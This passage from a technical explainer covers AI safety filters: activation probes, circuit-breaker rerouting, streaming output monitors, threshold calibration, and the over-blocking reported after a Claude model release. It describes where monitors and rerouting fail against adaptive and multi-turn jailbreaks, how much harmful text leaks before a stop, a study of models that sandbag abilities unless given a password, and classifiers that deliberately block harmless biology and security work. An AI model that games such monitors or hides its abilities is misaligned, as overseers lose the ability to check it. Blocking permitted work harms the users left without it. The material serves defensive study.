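| Selected probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
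| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Taking the highest running average solves the dilution problem but causes false alarms, because a long prompt has many passages that could score high by accident. This probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security. Cunningham and colleagues use a running average too, but they trained their probe differently and cut their test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so their experiment does not show how their probe would handle a prompt fifty times as long.

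The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Like other attention probes, it learns how much weight to give each token. Its design keeps a harmful passage from being averaged out in a long prompt and reduces the influence of a single odd token. They trained it only on short prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts gave a slightly lower weighted error, 2.38%, but took 22 times the resources. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 designs and found one that did about as well as the selected probe.

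The weighted error understates the gap between the selected probe and Flash on attacks, because a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. That weighting is reasonable when nearly all traffic is harmless. The "disguised attacks" in the table are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story, and the selected probe missed about twice as many of them as Flash did.

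Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but unlike Anthropic's, it relies on the probe alone when the score is very low or very high and sends only the uncertain cases in between to Flash. When 8% of the prompts went to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either detector alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. This design saves computation on obvious attacks as well as on harmless traffic, but a harmless prompt that scores very high gets no second check. Google has since put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

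### How much do probes gain from looking inside?

Anthropic claims that probes are harder to fool than filters that read text, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The published evidence does not fully support this claim. The bounty programme tested a system that was protected by a text classifier as well as a probe. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

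Another possible advantage is that activations contain information that the text does not. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. The monitors had to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or, in another task, an instruction planted in a tool's response. Some monitors read activations from the original run. Others read activations from the same model processing a paraphrase, a reformatted copy, or the original text with an extra system prompt.

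Oldfield and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Monitors that used the original activations had the highest average AUROC, but their lead over the best alternative was at most 0.014. The lead was larger when paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour. These monitors were more complex than linear probes, and they were used to detect changed answers, not dangerous content. Still, the small difference suggests that the main reason to use a probe is that it takes little compute.

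Probes also depend on the exact model they were trained on. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

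Across all updates, probes for personal data had such a drop in 57% of cases, while probes that separated dangerous requests from safe ones with similar wording had one in only 8%. A company that fine-tunes its model every month should therefore test its probes every month. This is less of a concern for a text classifier, which reads the same kind of input after each update. Damaged probes can be repaired without new labels. In a test of repair methods, Duan restored all 111 damaged probes by realigning the new activations with the old ones.

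A probe that works well on one collection of texts may do worse on another. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and measured F1, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that were correct. F1 was 99% on one standard collection but 83% and 84% on two others. The probes read only the model's last layer and were not tested against attackers trying to evade them.

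### Representation rerouting

A probe doesn't change the model and needs other software to stop the reply. Zou and colleagues instead changed the model to reroute the internal states that produce harmful text. An attacker who gets past a model's refusals can still reach those states, but rerouting is meant to make them useless.

The training uses two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set contains harmful replies. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues removed the users' requests from this set, because a request would have triggered the refusal instead of the harmful state. The retain set contains text that the model should process as before: ordinary conversations, harmless requests that look dangerous and, for Llama-3-8B, correct refusals.

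Two versions of the model process each example. One is a frozen copy of the original, with activations r_orig. The other has a small set of added, trainable weights and produces activations r_new. The training minimises

L = c_s × max(0, cos(r_orig, r_new)) + c_r × ‖r_orig − r_new‖

The first term applies to harmful examples. The cosine of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training turns the activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to their original direction. Because of the maximum with zero, turning them further does not reduce the loss. The second term applies to the retain set and penalises any distance between the old and new activations, which preserves how the model processes harmless text. At the start of training all the weight is on the first term (c_r = 0), and by the end both terms have equal weight.

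The later layers then cannot use the activations they receive to continue the harmful reply, so the text becomes incoherent or turns into a refusal. When Zou and colleagues gave a retrained model the opening words of a harmful answer, its activations changed direction before it generated its first token.

In their tests, average compliance with harmful requests, with and without attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B, another small open model. Scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1%. However, protection was weaker against kinds of harm unlike those in the training set, and the share of WildChat conversations that Llama refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

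Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same two sets of examples and set their thresholds to produce about as many refusals on WildChat as rerouting did, which allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. The table gives averages over four kinds of attack and one condition without an attack.

| Protection | Mistral-7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B: WildChat refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful requests answered | Llama-3-8B: WildChat refused |
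|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| With a linear probe | 19.0% | 3.6% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| With a small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| With rerouting | 11.2% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 6.2% |

Rerouting did best, and the larger probe came fairly close. But the probes had an easier test, because the attackers did not know about them and so did not try to evade them. These probes also lacked the weighted loss that Cunningham and colleagues later introduced, so a current probe might do better.

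*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) and *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) later found rerouting considerably less robust than the original results suggested, particularly against attackers with access to the model's internals and in multi-turn conversations.

Newer work mostly combines rerouting with other methods or looks for alternatives. *D-Judge* (2026) introduces a defence that rewrites replies without changing their meaning, to mislead the automated judge that an attacker uses to improve each attempt. Five multi-turn attacks had an average success rate of 17.0% against Llama-3-8B with rerouting alone, 10.7% with the new defence alone and 3.0% with both. *JPU* (2026) connects jailbreak defence with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of blocking its use.

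*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) showed that rerouting does not remove knowledge, using models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. After rerouting, no tested method for eliciting the ability without the password recovered more than 19% of it. But accuracy with the password stayed within 0.04 of its original level, and removing the added weights reversed the effect of rerouting.

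### An alarm or a changed model

A probe produces a score at every token, and the operator can store these scores with the rest of the trace. If the probe blocks too many chemistry students, the operator can raise the threshold for the next request and use the stored scores to see which earlier exchanges the new threshold would have let through. Rerouting has no threshold, so to make it stricter or more lenient, a developer has to change the training examples or settings and train again.

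Rerouting also doesn't alert the operator. If it garbles an answer to a harmless question, the serving software handles the result as an ordinary reply, and the operator may not learn of the mistake until a customer complains. If someone spends hours trying to obtain a nerve agent recipe, the operator won't know to review the account.

Rerouting, however, needs no additional software. Cunningham and colleagues found in testing that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can create effective jailbreaks even when the classifiers are good. A probe is exposed to such bugs because it depends on other software to read its score and stop the reply. A company that downloads an open model can also leave the probe out, while rerouting is built into the weights and stays until someone deliberately removes it.

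Zou and colleagues suggest combining rerouting with a probe. Rerouting changes the direction of the activations and often makes them much larger, so a probe could detect when it takes effect. The system could then stop the garbled reply and tell the user that the request has been flagged as harmful. The operator could log each detection, and would have to set the probe's threshold.

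## Stopping a response while it is being written

Both a probe and a text classifier can score a reply long before it is complete. The provider must decide how often to check the unfinished text and whether to let the customer read it in the meantime.

### Holding text back or releasing it at once

Suppose a model writes 80 tokens a second, a filter checks the reply after every 32 tokens, and each check takes 0.1 seconds. The model needs 0.4 seconds to write the first 32 tokens. If the provider holds text back until the filter has passed it, the customer sees the first words after about 0.5 seconds. The model keeps writing during the check, so the delay doesn't grow. A chat program can hide the gaps between batches by displaying each batch at an even pace.

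If the provider releases each token as soon as it is generated, the filter adds no delay, but the customer can read harmful text before the filter stops the response. In the worst case, the harmful passage starts with the first token of a batch. The customer receives 32 tokens before the check begins and another 8 while it runs, for a total of 40 tokens, or about 30 English words. If the passage starts with the last token of a batch, the customer receives 9 tokens of it.

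For batches of n tokens, a speed of v tokens per second and a check that takes c seconds:

delay when holding back = n/v + c

most tokens exposed when releasing at once = n + v × c

The second figure is the first multiplied by v. The customer either waits half a second or may receive half a second's worth of harmful text.

| How the provider checks a 400-token reply | First text appears after | Harmful tokens the customer may receive |
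|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end, holding everything back | 5.1 seconds | 0 |
| Every 32 tokens, holding back | 0.5 seconds | 0 |
| Every 32 tokens, releasing at once | almost no time | up to 40 |
| Every 8 tokens, holding back | 0.2 seconds | 0 |
| Every 8 tokens, releasing at once | almost no time | up to 16 |

The table assumes that the filter detects harmful text at the first check after it appears. If the filter needs another batch of 32 tokens to detect it, a customer who receives text as it is generated may get 72 tokens. Holding back each batch until it has been checked would also leak harmful text in this case, because the provider would already have released the first harmful batch.

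Smaller batches help in both modes, but only down to 8 tokens if a single copy of the filter runs the checks. The model writes 8 tokens in 0.1 seconds, which is as long as one check takes, so the filter is always busy. With smaller batches, checks would pile up.

Frequent checks also take a lot of computation if the classifier rereads the whole reply each time. For a reply of 1,024 tokens checked every 32 tokens, it would read 32 + 64 + … + 1,024 = 16,896 tokens, or 16.5 times the length of the reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a simulation of this procedure with the generative version of Qwen3Guard. Its running time rose much faster than the length of the reply, while that of the streaming version, which reads each token only once, rose roughly in proportion to length.

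### The choice in cloud services

Amazon and Microsoft both let customers choose whether to check each part of a reply before or after sending it. According to Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock, its platform for hosted models, the default synchronous mode holds back one or more pieces of the reply and applies the customer's filters before sending them. Asynchronous mode sends each piece immediately, checks it in the background, and blocks the rest of the reply once a filter finds a violation. Only synchronous mode can also mask personal data, for example by replacing a phone number with a placeholder.

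Microsoft's documentation from the same year describes a similar pair of modes for Azure. The default mode holds text back. The asynchronous filter lets tokens through immediately, and Microsoft promises a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 250 English tokens, or three seconds of writing at 80 tokens a second, and about six times the exposure in the example above.

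How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Forty tokens are only a small part of a long set of weapon instructions, but they are enough to reveal another customer's full name, address and card number. The kettle shop should therefore hold text back if its filter protects personal data. If the filter only keeps the agent from giving opinions about rival kettles, the shop can release text immediately. Early text is no use to a program that acts only on complete replies, so the provider can hold back the whole reply with little disadvantage.

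### Why whole-response classifiers misjudge fragments

Most text classifiers are trained on complete replies, so an unfinished reply differs from their training data. A fragment can also be misleading. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that first explains that poaching is illegal and damages communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide.

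They measured the effect by training classifiers of three sizes on complete replies, then testing them on both complete replies and replies still being written. For replies still being written, the classifier judged the text again after each token, and the system stopped the reply once the classifier had judged it harmful a set number of times. They chose this number, between 1 and 10, separately for each model. The table also includes their own design, the streaming content monitor.

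| Size of the classifier | Harmless replies flagged, judging complete replies | Harmless replies stopped, same classifier on fragments | Harmless replies stopped, streaming content monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

The two larger classifiers missed fewer than 2% of harmful replies when judging fragments, so their problem was false alarms. A classifier that judges a reply after every token has hundreds of chances to make a mistake, and at most ten mistakes were enough to stop a harmless reply. The 7-billion-parameter classifier also did worst on complete replies, which suggests that its training went badly, so the other two rows are better evidence.

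### The streaming content monitor

To train a filter on fragments of replies, a developer needs to know where in each reply the harm lies. Li, Sheng and colleagues built FineHarm, a collection of 29,000 prompts and replies with a label for every word. They took replies from an existing collection and added new ones from a model without safety training. The labels for the new replies came from a majority vote of three moderation tools.

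To label individual words as harmful, Li, Sheng and colleagues first compared how likely a safety-trained and an uncensored version of the same model were to produce each word. They also asked a strong language model to mark the harmful words. Neither method gave sensible labels, so they used a grammatical rule instead. A language model identifies the harmful sentences, and every noun, verb and adjective in them is labelled harmful. In "Steal the keys from the drawer", those words are "steal", "keys" and "drawer". The rule takes little effort to apply, but it is crude because it also labels harmless words such as "drawer", and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss subtler meanings.

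The monitor is a language model with two scorers. One gives each token a score, and the other scores the complete reply from its last token. The second scorer exists only during training, where it pushes the model to pick up early signs of how a reply will end. The training minimises

L = α × L_tok + (1 − α) × L_hol + β × L_logic

L_tok and L_hol are the penalties for wrong token scores and wrong reply scores, while α and β set their relative importance. The third penalty makes the two scorers agree that a harmful reply contains at least one harmful token:

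L_logic = −ln(1 − c_hol + c_hol × c_tok)

Here c_hol is the score of the whole reply and c_tok is the highest score of any token in it. If the reply scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If one token also scores 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. Without this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter monitor missed 7.6% of harmful replies instead of 2.8%.

The monitor stops a reply after k harmful tokens, and the operator chooses k. Raising k increased the share of flags that were correct from about 84% to 98% but reduced the share of harmful replies caught from about 99% to 91%. Li, Sheng and colleagues suggest a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer service.

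The monitor stopped half of the harmful replies within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it stopped them after 18% of their tokens. These percentages depend on how long the full replies would have been, and they don't measure how much harmful text came before the stop.

The monitor never resets its count of harmful tokens, so a long harmless reply is more likely to accumulate k wrongly flagged tokens. The harmless replies in FineHarm average only about 216 words, compared with about 416 for the harmful ones. A service that writes long reports should measure its own false alarms before relying on the monitor.

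### Qwen3Guard-Stream and the first harmful token

Alibaba's Qwen team labelled its training data by looking for the token at which a reply becomes unsafe. For every token in an unsafe reply, the team had several language models continue the text from that point, then used the generative version of Qwen3Guard to classify the completed replies. A token passed the first test if at least 85% of them were classified as unsafe or controversial.

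This test alone would set the boundary too early, because some models write harmful text even after an innocent opening. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, therefore reads only the text so far and judges whether it is already unsafe. The boundary is the first token that meets both conditions. Every token before it counts as safe, and every token from there on gets the label of the whole reply.

The filter is a Qwen3 model with two small classification layers on top. One classifies the prompt, and the other classifies each new token of the reply. The filter flags a reply only after classifying two tokens in a row as harmful, so a single odd score cannot stop the reply.

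The streaming versions, which read token by token, scored about two F1 points lower on average than the generative versions, which read the complete reply. The gap was larger in some settings. On prompts in about 40 languages, the smallest streaming version scored 64.4, compared with 74.8 for the generative version of the same size.

To test the timing, human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies. In nearly 86% of them, the first token that the filter flagged was in that sentence. Replies that included the model's reasoning were harder for the filter to judge, because reasoning is long and informal. In about two thirds of these, the filter detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens, which take 1.6 seconds to generate at 80 tokens a second. A service that hides the reasoning from its users can then stop the reply before they see anything.

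### StreamGuard and the likely continuation

A reply that promises to explain the first step in building a bomb has not yet revealed anything, so a filter that looks for the boundary may let it pass. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a filter called StreamGuard to estimate where such a text is heading. Its training target for an unfinished reply is the average harm of possible continuations:

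v_t = (1/M) × (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_M)

M is the number of continuations from token t, and h is the harm score, between 0 and 1, that a judge gives to each completed reply. The researchers sampled 16 continuations, four from each of four open models, and used Qwen3Guard as the judge. If 12 continuations score 1 and the other four score 0, the target is 0.75. A neutral opening such as "The" gets a low target even in a reply that later turns harmful, because most of its continuations are harmless. For the last token of each reply, the target is the reply's actual label.

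Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute, but the developer does it only while preparing the training data. When it runs, StreamGuard reads the text and outputs one number per token. Developers can reuse the targets to train a filter based on a different model, because the targets are tied to pieces of text and not to one model's tokens. A 1-billion-parameter version built on Google's Gemma 3 and trained with reused targets flagged 92.3% of harmful replies in time.

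Kavumba and colleagues tested the filters on the Qwen team's 813 unsafe replies. A flag counted as on time if it came before the end of the sentence the annotators had marked.

| Filter | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless replies flagged in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

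StreamGuard had about 22 more timely flags across the 813 replies. Its advantage comes from missing fewer replies altogether, since slightly more of its flags were late. It also had more timely flags in the comparisons between smaller models, so the lead is probably real, though small.

The choice of models that write the continuations made more difference. StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the replies on time with continuations from Llama 3 8B alone, but only 85.9% with Qwen2.5 7B alone. The forecast therefore depends partly on how models other than the one it protects tend to continue a reply. Kavumba and colleagues also tried using the highest harm score among the continuations instead of the average. This raised the share flagged on time to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms in the separate test from 4.5% to 6.8%.

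The test is also seriously limited because the annotators marked the first sentence in 91% of the replies, so it provides little evidence about replies that turn harmful on the second page, like the one about poaching. A timely flag can also come at the very end of the marked sentence, when a customer who receives the text as it is written may already have read the whole sentence.

Kavumba and colleagues also measured speed on a high-end graphics processor. One check took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, depending on the filter's size, while Llama 3 8B took 9.8 milliseconds to write a token. Even the largest filter could therefore just finish checking each token before the model had written the next one. For a model that writes 80 tokens a second, checking each token in 9.5 milliseconds would reduce the delay in the earlier example from 0.5 seconds to about 0.02 seconds.

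With a filter this fast, holding back text while it is checked causes a hardly noticeable delay. The remaining problem is how much text the filter needs before it recognises harm. An 8-billion-parameter filter that reads every token from an 8-billion-parameter model also needs nearly as much computing as the model itself. The reported speeds are averages from a test setup, and queues could add delay on a busy service.

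### Kelp and the model's internal states

Kelp, a filter from another group at Alibaba, avoids most of this cost by reading the protected model's activations. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, report that it has 20 million parameters and adds less than half a millisecond per token. Like the probes in Anthropic's production system, it keeps a running average, but it learns how much weight to give each token:

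s_t = (1 − z_t) × s_(t−1) + z_t × e_t

The list of numbers s is Kelp's memory of the risk so far, and e_t is the new evidence. The weights z_t lie between 0 and 1, and Kelp computes them from the current token and the memory. At z_t = 0.1, the memory moves a tenth of the way towards the new evidence, while at 0.9, new evidence such as a clear warning sign almost replaces the memory. Kelp also moves the memory slightly further in the direction of its latest change, to anticipate rising risk. Kelp's step size is only 1/2048, so this extra movement can hardly affect the score of a single token.

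Li, Wu and colleagues had labels only for complete replies. To train Kelp, they treated the first ten tokens of every reply as harmless and gave the last ten the label of the whole reply. They used two penalties for the tokens in between, one to discourage frequent changes in the score and another meant to keep the estimated risk from falling once it has risen. This avoids labelling words or sampling continuations, but it gives Kelp less information about where the harm begins.

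Kelp's developers also criticised earlier tests for using replies that the protected model had not written. For their own, they collected 268,000 prompts and replies from ten open models, five of which also accept images, and had another language model label the replies. When a single flagged token was enough to stop a reply, Kelp's average F1 was 15.61% higher than that of the best earlier method. The developers had to rebuild competing filters whose training code was not public, which may have put those filters at a disadvantage. F1 also doesn't measure how early a filter flags a reply.

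*NExT-Guard* (2026) proposes a streaming filter that needs no token labels and compares it with the content monitor, Kelp and Qwen3Guard-Stream. The paper too counts a flag at any point in the reply as a success. To find out how much harmful text each filter would let through, an operator should run them all on the same replies, including some that turn harmful late.

A company that runs its own model can use Kelp and save a lot of computing. The kettle shop uses a hosted model, so it would need a filter that reads text, such as StreamGuard or Qwen3Guard-Stream.

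### Withdrawn text and replies cut off midway

A provider that sends text as the model writes it will sometimes flag words already on the customer's screen. On its own chat page, it can delete them and show a notice. When the reply goes to another company's program, the provider can only stop sending, and that program must remove what it has displayed. Deletion may spare a child the rest of a disturbing passage, but it doesn't stop someone from recording the stream to collect dangerous instructions. A provider should therefore treat such instructions as disclosed once they have been sent.

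Stopping a reply partway can also cause harm. Suppose a customer asks the shop how to descale her kettle, and a false alarm stops the reply after the step about boiling vinegar in it but before the step about rinsing it out. A program that expects a complete order record may also fail when it receives half of one. The shop's software should therefore check why a reply ended and tell the customer if the reply is incomplete.

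Cutting a response at the end of a sentence leaves more readable text. *ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this to stop a model that keeps reasoning after it has found the answer. When the detector reacts, the software goes back to the nearest line or sentence boundary, discards the tokens after it and has the model write a short conclusion. A safety filter could go back in the same way, but only if the provider has held back the unfinished sentence from the user.

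The system can also rewrite text that the customer has not yet seen. The Qwen team combined its streaming filter with an existing method called CARE, which holds back 40 tokens. When the filter flags something, CARE discards the held text and steers the model towards a safer continuation, trying up to five times. In a test with a small Qwen model that answered without separate reasoning, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. With an independent classifier, the share rose from 64.7% to 95.7%. The judged quality of the replies also improved.

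The rewriting made users wait for about 70 extra tokens on average (0.9 seconds at 80 tokens a second), or 101 tokens (1.3 seconds) when the model reasoned first. About nine in ten of the test prompts were harmful, so the average wait in ordinary traffic would be much shorter. The method works best when the filter reacts within 40 tokens, because CARE cannot take back text the user has already received, and a new continuation would have to follow a harmful beginning.

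## Setting the alarm threshold

All these filters act when a score passes a threshold, and a small change in the threshold can cut off thousands of honest users or let a dangerous request through.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges in a month, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter flags 5,000 exchanges, or 0.05% of the traffic, including 95 of the 100 harmful ones. Only 1.9% of its flags are correct, and it blocks 4,905 harmless exchanges, about 52 for every harmful one it stops.

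Most flags are wrong because harm is rare. The filter wrongly flags only 0.049% of harmless exchanges, but there are nearly 100,000 of those for every harmful one. Even catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of correct flags only to 2.0%. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could flag no more than 95 harmless exchanges, or about one in 105,000.

You can't work out any of this from the flag rate alone. Suppose 4,000 exchanges are harmful the next month and the filter catches 3,800 of them, again raising 5,000 flags in total. Now 76% of the flags are right. The flag rate is still 0.05%, but the false positive rate, the share of harmless traffic that the filter flags, has fallen from 0.049% to 0.012%. The flag rate only gives the maximum possible number of false positives.

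To estimate the share of flags that are correct, the provider needs people to label a random sample of flagged exchanges. In a sample of 500 from the first month, reviewers would find nine or ten harmful exchanges, which would put the share between 1% and 3.5%. If they mistook 1% of the harmless exchanges for harmful, they would count about five too many and overestimate the share by half.

Misses are much harder to measure. The five missed attacks are among 9,995,000 unflagged exchanges, so reviewers would have to read about two million to find one. Providers therefore test filters on attacks they have written or collected, and the results may not hold for other attacks.

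### Many checks in one conversation

A filter that checks a reply every few tokens has many chances to be wrong. If each check has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 checks is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200 ≈ 2%

One harmless conversation in fifty would then be cut off. An automatic breaker that tests a signal every minute accumulates false trips in the same way.

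Neighbouring checks cover almost the same text, so their verdicts are not independent. The chance of any alarm would stay at 0.01% if all 200 checks always gave the same verdict, and would be about 0.1% if the verdict could change only every 20 checks.

Errors also cluster by subject. Suppose one conversation in a hundred concerns toxicology, and the chance of a false alarm is 1% per check in those conversations and zero in all others. The average is still 0.01% per check, and the filter interrupts only 0.87% of all conversations, but it interrupts 87% of those about toxicology.

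Smoothing reduces random errors. Averaging four independent scores halves their random variation, so the operator can set the threshold half as far above the average harmless score without causing more false alarms. The 16-token average in Anthropic's probe would cut the variation to a quarter if the token scores were independent, but tokens share context, so the gain is smaller. Smoothing does little to prevent false alarms for the toxicology student, whose scores are high throughout the conversation.

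### Calibrating on ordinary conversations

The operator can avoid guessing how errors combine by counting whole conversations. It runs the filter on, say, 100,000 ordinary conversations, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold to flag the top 100, or 0.1%. Another sample of the same size would typically have between 80 and 120 conversations above the threshold. With only 10,000 conversations, the expected number is 10 and the usual range is about 4 to 16.

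The refusal rate can change once the filter runs on production traffic. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The rate could as easily have risen, because Anthropic's customers ask about different things from the people in WildChat.

Suppose a filter flags 2% of conversations about biology and 0.02% of other conversations. On a service where 1% of conversations are about biology, it flags 0.04% overall. At a university where 20% are about biology, the same filter with the same threshold flags 0.42%. An operator should therefore measure the flag rate again whenever it gains a new group of customers or changes the model.

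### A threshold with a guarantee

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, turn calibration into a procedure called risk control, which limits the false alarm rate with a statistical guarantee. Their score s_t measures how safe an output looks at step t, so the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below a threshold λ. They define the false alarm risk over the whole output:

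R(λ) = P(s_t < λ at one or more steps, given that the output is safe)

This definition already accounts for repeated checks. The operator chooses a limit ε for the risk and collects n safe outputs with correct labels. If k of them would set off an alarm at a given threshold, the simpler version of the method picks the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The added 1 counts the next output as another false alarm. With 999 safe outputs and a limit of 1%, the filter may flag at most 9 of them. A limit of 0.05% requires at least 1,999 safe outputs, even if the filter flags none of them.

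The guarantee is that the false alarm risk stays within ε on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. An unlucky set can still give a threshold whose false alarm risk exceeds ε. A stricter version keeps the risk within ε for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. In the example, with that share at 10%, the threshold could flag only 4 of the 999 outputs, so the monitor would miss more harm.

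Both versions assume that the calibration data and the real traffic come from the same distribution. The limit on false alarms concerns only safe outputs, so a new kind of attack doesn't affect it, but a new group of honest users can. The limit also applies to all safe outputs together, so a filter can meet a 1% limit while flagging 30% of conversations about toxicology, if those are rare.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems and on harmful conversations. For mathematics, "unsafe" meant a wrong solution. Claude Haiku 4.5 or Mistral-7B wrote the solutions, and another model scored each step. They compared the single threshold with e-valuator, an existing method that estimates at every step whether the scores so far look more like those of a good output or a bad one.

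The single threshold kept false alarms within the limits, while one version of e-valuator exceeded its limit on Mistral's solutions at the 5% and 10% settings. The single threshold also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through a wrong solution.

The quality of the score mattered more than the method. On FineHarm, the monitors used scores from a streaming content monitor trained on that collection and caught nearly all harmful replies. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, they used scores from Llama Guard and caught fewer than 80%. Schirmer and colleagues also tried using Mistral's confidence in its own words as the score, which needs almost no extra computation. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, monitors using this score caught around half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% using the separate scoring model.

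These limits are far too loose for a large service. At 5%, the lowest limit Schirmer and colleagues discuss, the provider with 10 million exchanges could block about 500,000 harmless ones. Their results don't show how much harm a monitor would catch at 0.05%.

The procedure can also limit misses by using labelled unsafe outputs to find the lowest threshold that meets the limit. When that limit was strict, false alarms became frequent. This guarantee is also weaker in practice, because attackers change their methods and the calibration data no longer resembles their attacks. An operator with one threshold can set the rate of misses or of false alarms, but not both.

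### Who gets the false alarms

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but has stricter safeguards. When a classifier is triggered, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to a report by the security publication CSO reproduced on longform.social.

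Security researchers ran into these fallbacks in routine work. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, told CSO that the system had rerouted his requests about incident response and basic forensics. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that the model refused even to read a blog post. Security specialist Matt Suiche reported that the words "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. These are individual complaints from the first days after release, so we can't use them to estimate how often the fallbacks occurred, but they come from people whose jobs the classifiers were likely to affect.

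Much of this was intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block although the company knows they are probably harmless. The margin was larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic also published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should do:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
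| Prohibited | Ransomware, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

A blocked request to test a client's network is not a false positive by Anthropic's definition, even if the client has authorised the test. The tester still gets no answer, so counting only classifier mistakes leaves out authorised work that the classifier blocks.

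The restrictions on biology were even broader. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. The company accepted the false alarms because it believed the model could give someone making biological weapons abilities they could not find elsewhere, and because building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

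A small test on the website seconds0 measured the effect on 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Because the questions were all harmless, the 36% is a false positive rate, but it applies to exam questions, not ordinary traffic. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that the safeguards block high-school biology more often than virology.

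In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the earlier blocking had become a running joke and stopped some users' sessions mid-task. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

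The next version had looser cybersecurity filters. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, but elsewhere describes the same figure as a reduction in false positives. The two differ because part of the drop came from a new policy that lets users search for software vulnerabilities, so some requests that the filter had blocked as intended are now allowed. Similarly, the 85% figure for biology first covered all fallbacks and later only those on harmless elementary and medical questions. Neither announcement reports how many harmful requests the looser filters miss.

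Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's safeguards against work on advanced language models. After AI researchers protested, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards visible, apologised, and warned that users might see more false positives. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower. Making a filter visible therefore seems to require a wider margin, but users can't report the mistakes of a filter they don't know about.

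### Trusted access

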